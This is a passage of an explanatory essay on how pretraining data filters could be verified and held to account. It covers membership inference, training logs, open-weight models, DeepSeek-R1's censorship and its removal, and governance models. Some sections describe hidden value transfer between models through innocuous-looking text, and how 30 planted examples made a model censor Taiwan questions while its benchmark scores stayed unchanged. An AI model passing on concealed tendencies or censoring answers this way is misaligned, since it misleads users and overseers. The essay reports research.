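In the best-controlled experiment, Banaei and colleagues repeated the official midtraining of the smallest Olmo 2 model, inserting one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's own model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. No real investigator could have such a close comparison. Even so, at a 1% false-positive rate, their main test detected only 3.8% of the new documents that the model had been trained on once. A refined version, with a separate cut-off for each type of source, detected 31.4%.

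The main test is nearly useless for showing that a page was left out of the training data. Suppose a developer trained on 500 of 1,000 pages, and the test flags 19 of those 500 and, by mistake, 5 of the others. The developer used 481 of the 976 unflagged pages, or 49%. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that the developer used the clinic's page from 50% to 49%.

The tests work better on repeated text and on collections of documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had also found this for collections. In the Olmo experiment, the test detected most research papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. With 13 pairs of documents, each matching one from the collection with a similar one from outside it, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. It needed 87 pairs when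 the reference model was a publicly available earlier version. A newspaper with thousands of articles could therefore treat a negative result as real evidence that the developer hadn't used them, provided it had similar unused articles and a close reference model, but the clinic has too few pages. Banaei and colleagues also inserted their documents near the end of training, and a page from early in pretraining would probably be harder to detect.

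In a dispute, a positive result needs a known rate of false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can estimate this rate for a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know the training data and can't afford to train copies without the disputed text. It allows three exceptions: getting the model to reproduce the text, detecting a watermark in the data, and planting random strings called "canaries". The clinic could generate 1,000 such strings and publish one, chosen by lot. If a later model assigned that string a higher probability than the other 999, the chance of this being luck would be one in a thousand. But all three methods can prove only that a text was used, not that it was excluded. If the canary leaves no trace, a filter may have removed the page, or the model may have learned nothing detectable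 from it.

### Proving what went into training

A developer that cooperates can provide much stronger evidence. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) have the developer give a verifier its training data in order, its code, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The verifier repeats the training for some intervals and checks that each result is close to the next saved copy. For the other intervals, the verifier checks how well each saved copy predicts the training data. Each copy should do best on the data that came immediately before it, because a model briefly predicts text unusually well just after training on it. This second kind of check takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

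To stop a developer from inventing a convenient dataset afterwards, a program uses a fingerprint of the whole dataset to shuffle the documents into their training order. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the data.

In tests on a small GPT-2 model, these checks were good at catching a developer that claimed to have used more data than it had. The checks would therefore help verify a claim that a corpus included, say, a minority language. They are worse at detecting data that a developer used but didn't declare, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about, and repeating a few intervals will miss a small addition elsewhere. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. For the same reason, it can't prove that a developer left out a particular page.

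*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that lets outsiders check what a developer trained on. During training, a separate program writes a signed log entry for every update, with fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. The model at the end of one update has to match the model at the start of the next, which leaves no gap for undeclared training. The program also repeats about 1% of the updates, and the developer can't predict which. To check whether a page was used, a verifier searches the log for fingerprints of the page's passages. If none match, that is evidence that the developer didn't train on those passages, because the log accounts for every update.

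In tests on a 2-billion-parameter model split across two processors, the system made training take up to 19% longer. It works best in set-ups like this one, so the delay could be larger in others. Its practical version depends on developers being unable to tamper with the logging program, even though the program runs on their own machines. The system matches exact sequences of tokens, so a page with a few changed words could go undetected. The log also covers only the training run, so it could show that the clinic's page wasn't used, but not whether a filter had removed it.

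Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, but proving all of training this way is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for each update of an image-recognition network. At that speed, the 23,852 updates in the midtraining that Banaei and colleagues repeated would take about 248 days to prove, and a language model's updates are much harder to prove. Liang and colleagues therefore prove only how the finished model performs on text that an auditor picks after the developer has locked the model. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes under a minute. An auditor could use this method to establish that a model predicts group B's writing worse than group A's, but not to establish what the developer had filtered out.

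*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which lets auditors check a dataset without seeing it. The developer first commits to the dataset by publishing a code that fixes the contents without revealing them. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, together with a proof that the answers are right. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests the same approach to audits. An auditor could request the removal rates for A and B, but only if the developer had also committed to the documents it had before filtering, because the finished corpus alone can't show how many are missing. Developers could start with something simpler and commit to a list of document fingerprints before and after each filter. If the clinic's page were on one list and not on the next, auditors could tell which filter removed it.

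### Letting an auditor inspect the data in confidence

An auditor with access to the unfiltered documents could repeat the filtering, read what was removed, and look at the developer's internal comparison of alternatives. Of the methods here, only this one lets an auditor check the developer's reasons as well as its numbers. Choi and colleagues already assume a verifier that the developer trusts with its data and code. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest doing the work on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so that only fingerprints of the data need to leave the developer's control. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicts that commercial concerns will still make developers hesitate.

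The auditor would only have to read a small sample. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 documents at random from each group in the invented corpus and finds that the filter removed 50 of A's and 150 of B's. B's removal rate is then very likely between 13% and 17%. If the auditor instead drew 2,000 documents from the whole corpus, only about 100 would be B's, and the plausible range would widen to roughly 8% to 22%. An auditor therefore needs permission to sample by group. They also shouldn't accept a sample that the developer has picked.

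The developer could still show the auditor a different corpus or a milder filter than it actually used. To rule this out, the auditor would need fingerprints that the developer committed to before training, and some way to connect them to the finished model, such as repeating parts of training. The developer also has to keep the documents it rejects or be able to retrieve them from a public archive.

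Everyone else would have to trust the auditor on much of this, because the evidence would stay confidential. But the auditor could publish the removal rates and the developer's reasons without publishing the corpus, and could tell the clinic which rule removed its page.

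## Do open-weight models inherit these choices or escape them?

An audit of one developer's records covers only the models that developer trained. But some developers let anyone download a model's parameters, and other people train those parameters further and release the result under a new name. Suppose the village clinic puts one of these retrained models, which is free, on its website to answer parents' questions. If a blocklist had removed pages on breastfeeding from the original corpus, the clinic would be harmed both as an author whose pages were removed and as a user of a model trained without them. The company that released the retrained model might never have seen the blocklist.

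### What comes with the download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its code and either its training data or the means to rebuild it. Developers call both kinds "open source", which blurs the difference. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, counts Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma among the models that are usually only open-weight.

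The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That information must include how they selected, processed and filtered the data, which is more than the EU's public summary requires. But developers don't have to release the data itself. They must say where to get any data that is public or for sale, and they need only describe data that they can't share.

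Some free-software advocates objected that training data serves as a model's source code, because it is what you would edit to make a different model. The Initiative replied that nobody can lawfully publish hospital records or many copyrighted works, so a rule requiring publication would exclude any model trained on them. The objection has some force for accountability, since outsiders can search a published corpus but have to trust a description. Still, a developer that met the Initiative's rule would reveal far more about its filters than most do now.

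Anyone can download the parameters of every model in this table. The last column uses the December 2026 lists from AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group that grades training data summaries.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining data | EU training data summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | Published | On none of the lab's lists |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Means to rebuild it published | Published, with very good grades |
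| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Not published | Missing, in the lab's view |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Not published | On none of the lab's lists |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | Not published | On none of the lab's lists |

A researcher can learn much more from Olmo 3's published corpus than from a summary. For the last three models, outsiders have neither. Wan and colleagues found a similar split among companies that release the parameters of their main models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. That is below the average for all the companies in the index, including those that release no parameters.

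Parameters are still useful to researchers. Waight and colleagues could test the effect of Chinese state media only because they could download Llama 2 and train it further. But these experiments show how a model behaves, and a user who downloads Qwen may know no more about its filters than someone who pays for a closed model.

Researchers can learn a little about closed models by studying fully open ones. Baack argues in *What should open source AI aspire to be?* that open models can serve as stand-ins because open and closed developers still curate data in similar ways. Early open projects copied what OpenAI had published, and challengers such as DeepSeek now publish methods to catch up with the American leaders. Studying Olmo's filters can therefore help researchers decide what to ask OpenAI, though it can't reveal OpenAI's word list. Such stand-ins are also becoming rarer. Baack's co-speaker,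 Kasia Odrozek, says that developers used to share large pretraining datasets often but now rarely do, because of legal risk and competition.

### Can a user put back what a filter removed?

A copy of a model has the same gaps as the original, and a clinic using the copy can't switch off a filter that ran before training began. The clinic can paste its page on breastfeeding into the prompt for the model to use in that conversation. For anything the page doesn't cover, the model has only what it learned in training.

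The best evidence on how hard it is to restore a model's missing knowledge comes from safety researchers trying to make it difficult. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and filtered out text related to dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to restore harmless midtraining documents that the blocklist had caught, so it removed only 5% of the midtraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

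The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. On questions about the filtered subject, they did no better than chance in one of two formats. The team then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and they still resisted learning it. Safeguards that the team had added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid those safeguards but didn't fill the gap left by the filter. So someone who adapts a downloaded filtered model is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

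O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't many, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They expect good text on the subject to be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make. This obstacle mostly disappears for a harmless subject such as breastfeeding, because anyone can collect pages about it.

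Later experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases inside documents. They then calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest models, it would need about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computation to match document filtering and a seven-thousandth to match word-and-phrase filtering. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

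*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found document filtering much easier to undo. The largest filtered model (about a billion parameters) needed training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Catching up took 20 times as much text when the researchers had also trained the model, throughout pretraining, to predict some of the removed documents badly. But the unfiltered model had received no extra training on medical papers, so the filtered one may have caught up partly by learning the papers' style.

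*Deep Ignorance* used test questions that a model wouldn't be able to answer from style alone, which may explain some of the disagreement. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also reports that further training can restore almost all of a filtered ability, though the compute required rises with model size. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and dispute that the missing knowledge explains the models' resistance to tampering.

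Each of these experiments removed as much of one subject as the researchers could find. A quality classifier or C4's word list thins out many subjects at once, and nobody has measured how much computing it would take to reverse that. Computing may not be the main difficulty, because users have to know what is missing before they can restore it. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what large developers had said about such filtering and found no precise account of what anyone had removed or how much.

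They also suspect that filters work differently on values. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and these didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models did. They suggest that scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or obliging without any precise knowledge. If so, users can change these traits more easily than they can add missing knowledge. This doesn't contradict Tice and colleagues, whose model kept its tendencies through ordinary post-training, because that training wasn't aimed at removing them.

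### Values in text that another model wrote

A model can also inherit values from another model that its developer never downloaded. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text or predictions from another, the teacher. If the teacher's answers openly favour one side, the student may learn to do the same. In subliminal learning, the student picks up a teacher's preference from text that seems unrelated to that preference.

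Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any output containing anything but numbers, and the researchers train the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

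*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the original experiments as finding that this worked only when teacher and student shared a base model, the pretrained model from which both were made. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when two models start from the same parameters, a training step that makes the numbers the student generates more like the teacher's also tends to make the rest of its behaviour more like the teacher's.

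*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the condition isn't absolute. It used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, whose pretraining differed in known ways. In the table, a run has a clear effect if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any of the comparison students, which had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

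| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear effect | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a sharper divide when it tested an ability, counting letters. A Qwen model improved after training on a skilled copy's answers to unrelated questions. Nvidia's Nemotron, a model from another family, learned practically nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for a comparison model.

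These preferences are probably not values, because values have to persist across different ways of asking. In one test by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% without one. The effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues produced it by updating all the parameters of a smaller model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that most studies can't distinguish a student model that has come to like owls from one that just mentions them more.

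The Olmo team used text from Qwen to train a model of a different family, so Qwen probably passed on little through hidden patterns in the text, and what the text openly said probably mattered more. The risk is greater between models built from the same downloaded weights. If a developer trains a Qwen model on the output of someone else's retrained Qwen, the new model could pick up a tendency that no filter would find in the text.

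DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, offers a test of ordinary distillation. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) starts with 10,030 questions that R1 refused to answer or answered by reciting an official Chinese position, although the other models checked hadn't flagged the questions as unsafe. DeepSeek had also made six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. These smaller models gave censored answers to at most 0.3% of the same questions, presumably because the examples contained very little censorship.

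A small number of training examples can pass censorship on to another model. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored about the same in mathematics and science as it did without the 30 added answers, so a developer that checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

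The low rate for DeepSeek's own small models may depend on how the questions are asked. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that the largest of the six would refuse, and found refusals on Tibet, protests, human rights and most other topics that are sensitive in China. The two teams generated and asked their questions differently, but that may not explain such a large gap.

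### Removing the refusals from DeepSeek-R1

Most of R1's censorship seems to date from after pretraining. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained model as V3, its general chatbot. Naseh and colleagues chose 10,030 questions that R1 censored, and V3 gave censored answers to only 13.4% of them. Choosing the questions this way exaggerates the difference between the models, but V3 should still have censored far more of them if the shared pretraining were the main cause.

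In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 called R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 questions on them in several languages. It then trained R1 on fuller answers, but didn't disclose their exact sources. The model's download page, *R1 1776*, describes it as unbiased and accurate. Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 examples, with people and language models as judges, and found its reasoning as good as before.

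Independent tests confirm that the refusals largely went away, with R1 1776 refusing none of the 10,030 questions. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer most of these questions, and had two OpenAI models judge which answer was more factual. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer 58% of the time and o3 chose it 62.5%. In one case, according to GPT-4.1, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Language models aren't ideal judges of Chinese history, but the result suggests that R1 had learned many of the facts in pretraining and that later training had hidden them. Perplexity therefore had a much easier task than someone trying to restore facts that a filter had removed from the pretraining data.

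Rager and colleagues found that compressing a model could bring the refusals back. They tested a smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters. The uncompressed version refused none of the sensitive Chinese topics they checked, but an 8-bit version, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of them with the same stock reply as DeepSeek's model. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed version but was serving customers the compressed one. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. People who run large models on their own computers often use compressed copies, so they can't rely on a test of the original.

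The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models. R1's answers differed markedly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but those from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not.

Microsoft also retrained R1. Its *MAI-DS-R1* page reports using 110,000 examples about safety and refusals, and about 350,000 in many languages on topics where people had reported bias. The company says this unblocked most of the questions R1 had refused. The model's Azure page warns that it may have inherited limitations from R1 and probably still works best in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's choice of languages thus seems to have persisted through retraining that covered many others.

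*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats R1's censorship as neither cleanly removable nor permanent, though the evidence suggests that refusals can be removed fairly cleanly. But Perplexity and Microsoft chose which topics counted as censored and what a good answer looked like, and Perplexity didn't say where its answers came from. A user who switches from R1 to Perplexity's version, R1 1776, replaces some of DeepSeek's choices with Perplexity's.

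Whether a derived model escapes its original developer's values therefore depends largely on how the original model acquired them. A modest amount of training can remove refusals that the developer added late. A gap left by a filter remains until somebody trains the model on the missing text. The least understood case is a tone absorbed from the corpus, such as the warmth towards the Chinese government that Waight and colleagues produced with scripted news. The tests of R1 1776 counted refusals and compared facts, so they don't show whether Perplexity's training changed the tone of answers on subjects outside its 300 topics.

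### Who answers for a derived model?

A company that retrains an open-weight model takes on EU duties of its own only if the retraining uses at least a third of the original computation, which it rarely does. DeepSeek reported pretraining the model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, a third of which is nearly 5 trillion. If each of the 460,000 examples Microsoft used to retrain R1 ran to 5,000 tokens, they would total 2.3 billion, about a two-thousandth of the threshold.

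Microsoft published a training data summary for its version anyway. It describes the data it added, up to March 2025, and says it chose this data to make the model less harmful and more responsive on blocked topics. That is a clearer reason than many developers give. But the summary doesn't cover DeepSeek's pretraining data, and the law wouldn't have required that even if Microsoft had passed the threshold.

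A reader who wants to know about the filters would have to ask DeepSeek, which has until August 2027 to publish a summary because R1 is an older model. The open-source exemption may also spare it the confidential file on selection and filtering, since R1 has a permissive licence and probably falls below the threshold for systemic risk. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for pretraining at six operations per token for each parameter in use, and DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters at a time:

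6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but unless it does so for R1, no regulator is entitled to documentation of how DeepSeek filtered the model's corpus. The exemption does little harm with Olmo 3 or Apertus, whose developers publish their methods. It matters most when a developer releases the parameters and keeps everything else private.

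The AI Office may find it hard to enforce the Act on developers outside the EU. Article 54 requires them to appoint a representative in the EU but exempts the same open-source models. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duty to publish summaries began and, according to the Dublin lab, still hasn't published one for it. The AI Office has some leverage over OpenAI, which sells other services in Europe. It has much less over a laboratory that has no European customers and posts a file online. Even if the Commission made a developer withdraw a model, copies would remain on other people's computers.

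Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. The AI Office can then ask that company about the training data, but the company can't describe a corpus it has never seen.

These chains can be long. Perplexity's download page lists R1 1776 as one of 285 retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1, and 11 more models build on R1 1776. Developers who reuse the parameters don't take on DeepSeek's duty to explain the original corpus. If the clinic used one of those 11 models and asked its developer why it gave so little information about breastfeeding, the developer could truthfully blame a corpus it had never seen. Perplexity could say the same, and DeepSeek wouldn't have to answer.

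## Who else could decide, and to whom would they answer?

If DeepSeek published every filter it used, the village clinic might find out why its model had so little information about breastfeeding, but the next model might have no more. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. One is that publicity changes the behavior only of people who are vulnerable to it. Another is that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, which would be hard for a clinic.

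*The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (Fox, 2007) describes a watchdog that invested heavily in making nominally public data on American farm subsidies usable. The story got a lot of press, but government payments to large agribusiness corporations still went up.

This is a good argument against stopping at disclosure, but disclosure is still necessary because nobody can question a filter they have never heard of. Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability, and adds that without possible sanctions, giving information commits the giver to nothing. Disclosure also needs readers who know what to look for. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience. GPT-3's quality filter had such an audience in the researchers who tested it on student newspapers, but OpenAI had no duty to reply to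 them.

Two things could therefore change: who makes the choices, and who can demand an answer afterwards. People have experimented much more with the first.

### A thousand volunteers

BigScience involved more people than any other project here. From May 2021, over a thousand participants spent a year on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and on ROOTS, its 1.6-terabyte corpus. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants chose the text. They drafted an ethical charter, then held hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, where people could propose and document sources in their own languages. The hackathons and the tool built for them produced a catalogue of 252 sources, and participants suggested another 456 websites. Sources the community picked made up 62% of the corpus.

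The rest came from OSCAR, a processed copy of Common Crawl. BigScience used it because it wanted comparability with earlier models and was about a third short of the text its computing budget called for. Native speakers set the filter thresholds for each of OSCAR's 13 languages, using a tool that showed them what a setting would remove. They also wrote the word lists. The project asked them to target pornographic spam, not sexual vocabulary in general, and to let some spam through rather than delete good pages. A page on breastfeeding would probably have had a better chance of being kept under those instructions than under C4's borrowed list.

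The filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents, 17.2% of the English and 48.8% of the Bengali. Bengali pages may contain more spam, or the Bengali speakers may have been stricter, but the percentages alone don't show which.

The project chose its languages mainly according to who took part. African languages made up 0.4 gigabytes, about 0.03% of the text in human languages (French and Arabic, which many Africans write, are counted separately). Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on medium and large digitised sources over-represents privileged voices, and that it is nearly impossible to identify everyone whose text is in a web crawl and ask for consent. The large team also made ordinary mistakes, such as a bug that restricted the GitHub code to programs under one family of licences.

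The volunteers had a say before the decisions were made. Bovens calls this participation and distinguishes it from accountability, in which people have to justify what they did afterwards. BigScience's governance group also planned for what happens after the decisions. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposes a chain of contracts in which providers hand text to hosts and hosts lend it to the people who train models, with each contract passing on the restrictions in the one before. If people found their private information or commercial property in the data without their consent, the host would have to remove it. Model builders could not pass copies on, and might have to fetch a fresh version at intervals so that deletions reach them.

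A Data Stewardship Organization would bring everyone together, supply standard contracts and advise on disputes. But it would not be a party to the contracts, so it would have little power of its own to punish anyone. The right to contest covers removing text, so it would not help a clinic that wants its page included. Jernite and colleagues report that drafting legal agreements that worked across countries was among the hardest parts of the work.

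### Only text with permission

Openly licensed corpora avoid much of the consent problem by using only text whose owners have allowed anyone to reuse it, or whose copyright has expired. The largest in 2025 was the Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues built from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and computer code (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). They rejected some well-known collections because they couldn't trust the licence labels. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the Common Pile performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets.

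The researchers made the decisions themselves, but they published the corpus, the code and the weight of every source, so anyone can see whom the rules leave out. Developers who use unlicensed text can seldom risk publishing all this. To find licensed web pages, the team searched 52 crawls for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where everything was openly licensed. The clinic's site would be left out, because the clinic probably never thought to attach a licence, and even with one the site would be too small to be checked.

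The Common Pile at first leaned towards official documents and old books, as critics say such a corpus must. After filtering, patents made up 36% of its text. The team cut them to 4% of the training mix and repeated research papers up to six times. It estimates that about half of the original collection dates from 2020 or later, although much of that is presumably code. Reweighting sources can thus correct much of the skew, but it can't supply missing text. News made up 0.038% of the mix and came from just 20 outlets. A free licence suits an organisation that wants to spread its message more than one that lives by selling news, and one of the 20 is Tasnim, an Iranian agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards.

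The models trained on the Common Pile did worst on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links scores on one of these tests to personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile covers poorly. It would also leave out most writing by the quilters whom quality classifiers marked down, because few of them attach open licences to their work.

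The objection is much stronger for other languages. *The German Commons* (2025) describes an openly licensed German corpus of 154 billion tokens. News and cultural texts make up 82% of it, and most of the cultural texts date from the 18th to the 20th century. Science makes up 0.54%. The paper warns of "nostalgia bias" and a probable Western Protestant slant. A model trained on the corpus might learn more about what doctors told mothers in 1890 than about what they say now. The whole corpus is also less than 3% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining run, so reweighting wouldn't help a developer much.

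### Commons and national models

In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, a paper for Open Future, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) argue that a licence is not enough. They propose that a trusted institution look after a dataset, control access and negotiate with developers, while a community shares in the decisions. Wikipedia already works roughly this way, with a foundation that runs it and volunteers who write the rules. Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit, collected voice recordings from volunteers to build language tools and designed a licence that combines sharing with communal control.

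Te Hiku Media can say fairly well who its community is. For a general web corpus, the community would be everyone who has written anything online, and Tarkowski and Warso accept that in some cases "community" can only mean people with a stake in the data. They also warn that without support for contributors, only people with money and spare time will be able to take part. This gives the companies that most want the data their easiest route to capturing a commons, since they can pay staff to attend every meeting. A commons could pay its members and limit the seats that any company holds, but somebody has to fund this. A commons seems better suited to a particular language or archive than to trillions of words from everywhere.

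States can also pay for models directly. BLOOM was trained on a French public supercomputer, and two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus. In principle, whoever runs such a project answers to its funders, and through them to a parliament that can ask questions and cut the budget. But researchers choose the filters, and a parliament is far more likely to ask what a model cost than why its toxicity threshold is 0.3. The Apertus team still explained its choices better than most commercial developers do. The danger of public funding is that a government could use it to get more of its own material, such as press releases, into the corpus.

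### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, producing more than 1,100 statements and some 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, looked for statements with support across opinion groups, and turned them into a constitution. Roughly half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic then trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics.

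That experiment concerned post-training, where people decide on a page or two of principles. No developer appears to have asked a representative sample of the public to decide on a pretraining filter. The native speakers who set BigScience's thresholds came closest, but they were volunteers on the project.

A few hundred sampled documents are enough to show people what a filter does, and they can then say which losses they would accept. They don't need to read trillions of words, just as voters don't need to read every tax return to have a view on tax rates. A harder problem is that whoever writes the question has much of the power. Anthropic and its partner chose the topic, moderated the statements and decided how to turn them into principles. A majority may also care little about a filter that mainly removes a minority's writing, so people from the affected groups would need more seats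 than their share of the population would give them.

Choosing panel members by lot makes it harder for a company or a campaign to pack the panel with its supporters. But the panel disbands after it votes, and its decision is only advice unless the developer has promised to follow it or explain in writing why it didn't.

### An auditor with a regulator behind it

Fox argues that the most meaningful answers come from bodies that can investigate and produce new information, as well as reveal what already exists. An auditor with access to the unfiltered documents could do this. It wouldn't need the power to punish, because a regulator could enforce its findings. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices usually can't enforce their own findings and rely on a parliament to do it.

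The AI Office can fine a developer for failing to document its filters, but generally not for choosing unreasonable ones. The rules don't require developers to justify their filters to an auditor who can look at what they removed. That auditor would also have to be independent, because if developers hired and paid their own auditors, lenient ones would get more work.

A regulator with power over pretraining data could use it to censor. China's system, in which developers answer to a regulator for their sources, shows that this worry is reasonable. One safeguard is to limit what the regulator can decide. It could rule on whether a developer applied its own published rule, gave its real reason and measured the effects on different groups, but not on which viewpoints to include. It could also be allowed to order developers to restore wrongly removed pages, but not to remove lawful ones. That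 would make it much less useful to a censor, though a determined government could still use it to force propaganda into the data. Publishing rulings and allowing appeals to a court would make this harder to hide, but none of these safeguards would help much in a country without independent courts.

### Several models with different values

Every corpus favours someone. Even an unfiltered crawl over-represents people with time, money and a good internet connection. Some people would say this makes all these procedures a search for something that doesn't exist, but a choice can be badly made even when no single choice is correct. For example, a filter that a developer introduced to remove pornography is a poor one if it also removes medical advice.

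If developers can't be neutral, they could state their values openly and let users pick. The advantages are that no single office decides for everyone, a bad decision in one corpus affects only one family of models, and little new law is needed.

Models would vary less than the number of brands suggests, however, because so many developers start from Common Crawl and reuse one another's filters. Customers can't compare corpora that developers keep secret, and few would choose a chatbot based on how its training data was deduplicated. Competition also does nothing for people as authors, since a developer would hardly notice if the clinic stopped using a model that doesn't reflect its page. Competition therefore works best when combined with disclosure, and it leaves developers answerable mainly to paying customers.

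The table compares the arrangements on the four parts of accountability. The audit row describes what an audit system could do, since nobody has yet applied one to pretraining filters.

| Arrangement | Duty to explain | Who can question | Who can judge | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | From its own charter | Participants | Participants, by consensus | Removal of contested text |
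| Openly licensed corpora | None, but makers publish a lot | Anyone, informally | Anyone, informally | Bad publicity, disuse |
| Data commons | From its own rules | Its community | Institution and community | Loss of access for developers |
| National models | To funders | Parliament | Parliament, public auditors | Budget cuts |
| Public deliberation | Only if promised | The panel, while it sits | The panel, as advice | None |
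| Audit with a regulator | In law | The auditor | The regulator, then courts | Fines, orders to correct |
| Competition | None | Customers, if they ask | Customers | Lost sales |

Only audits backed by a regulator would make every developer legally accountable, including those that never volunteered, but they would not settle who should choose the values. They would therefore work well alongside deliberation, which addresses who should choose but does not legally bind every developer.

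### One threshold, from proposal to appeal

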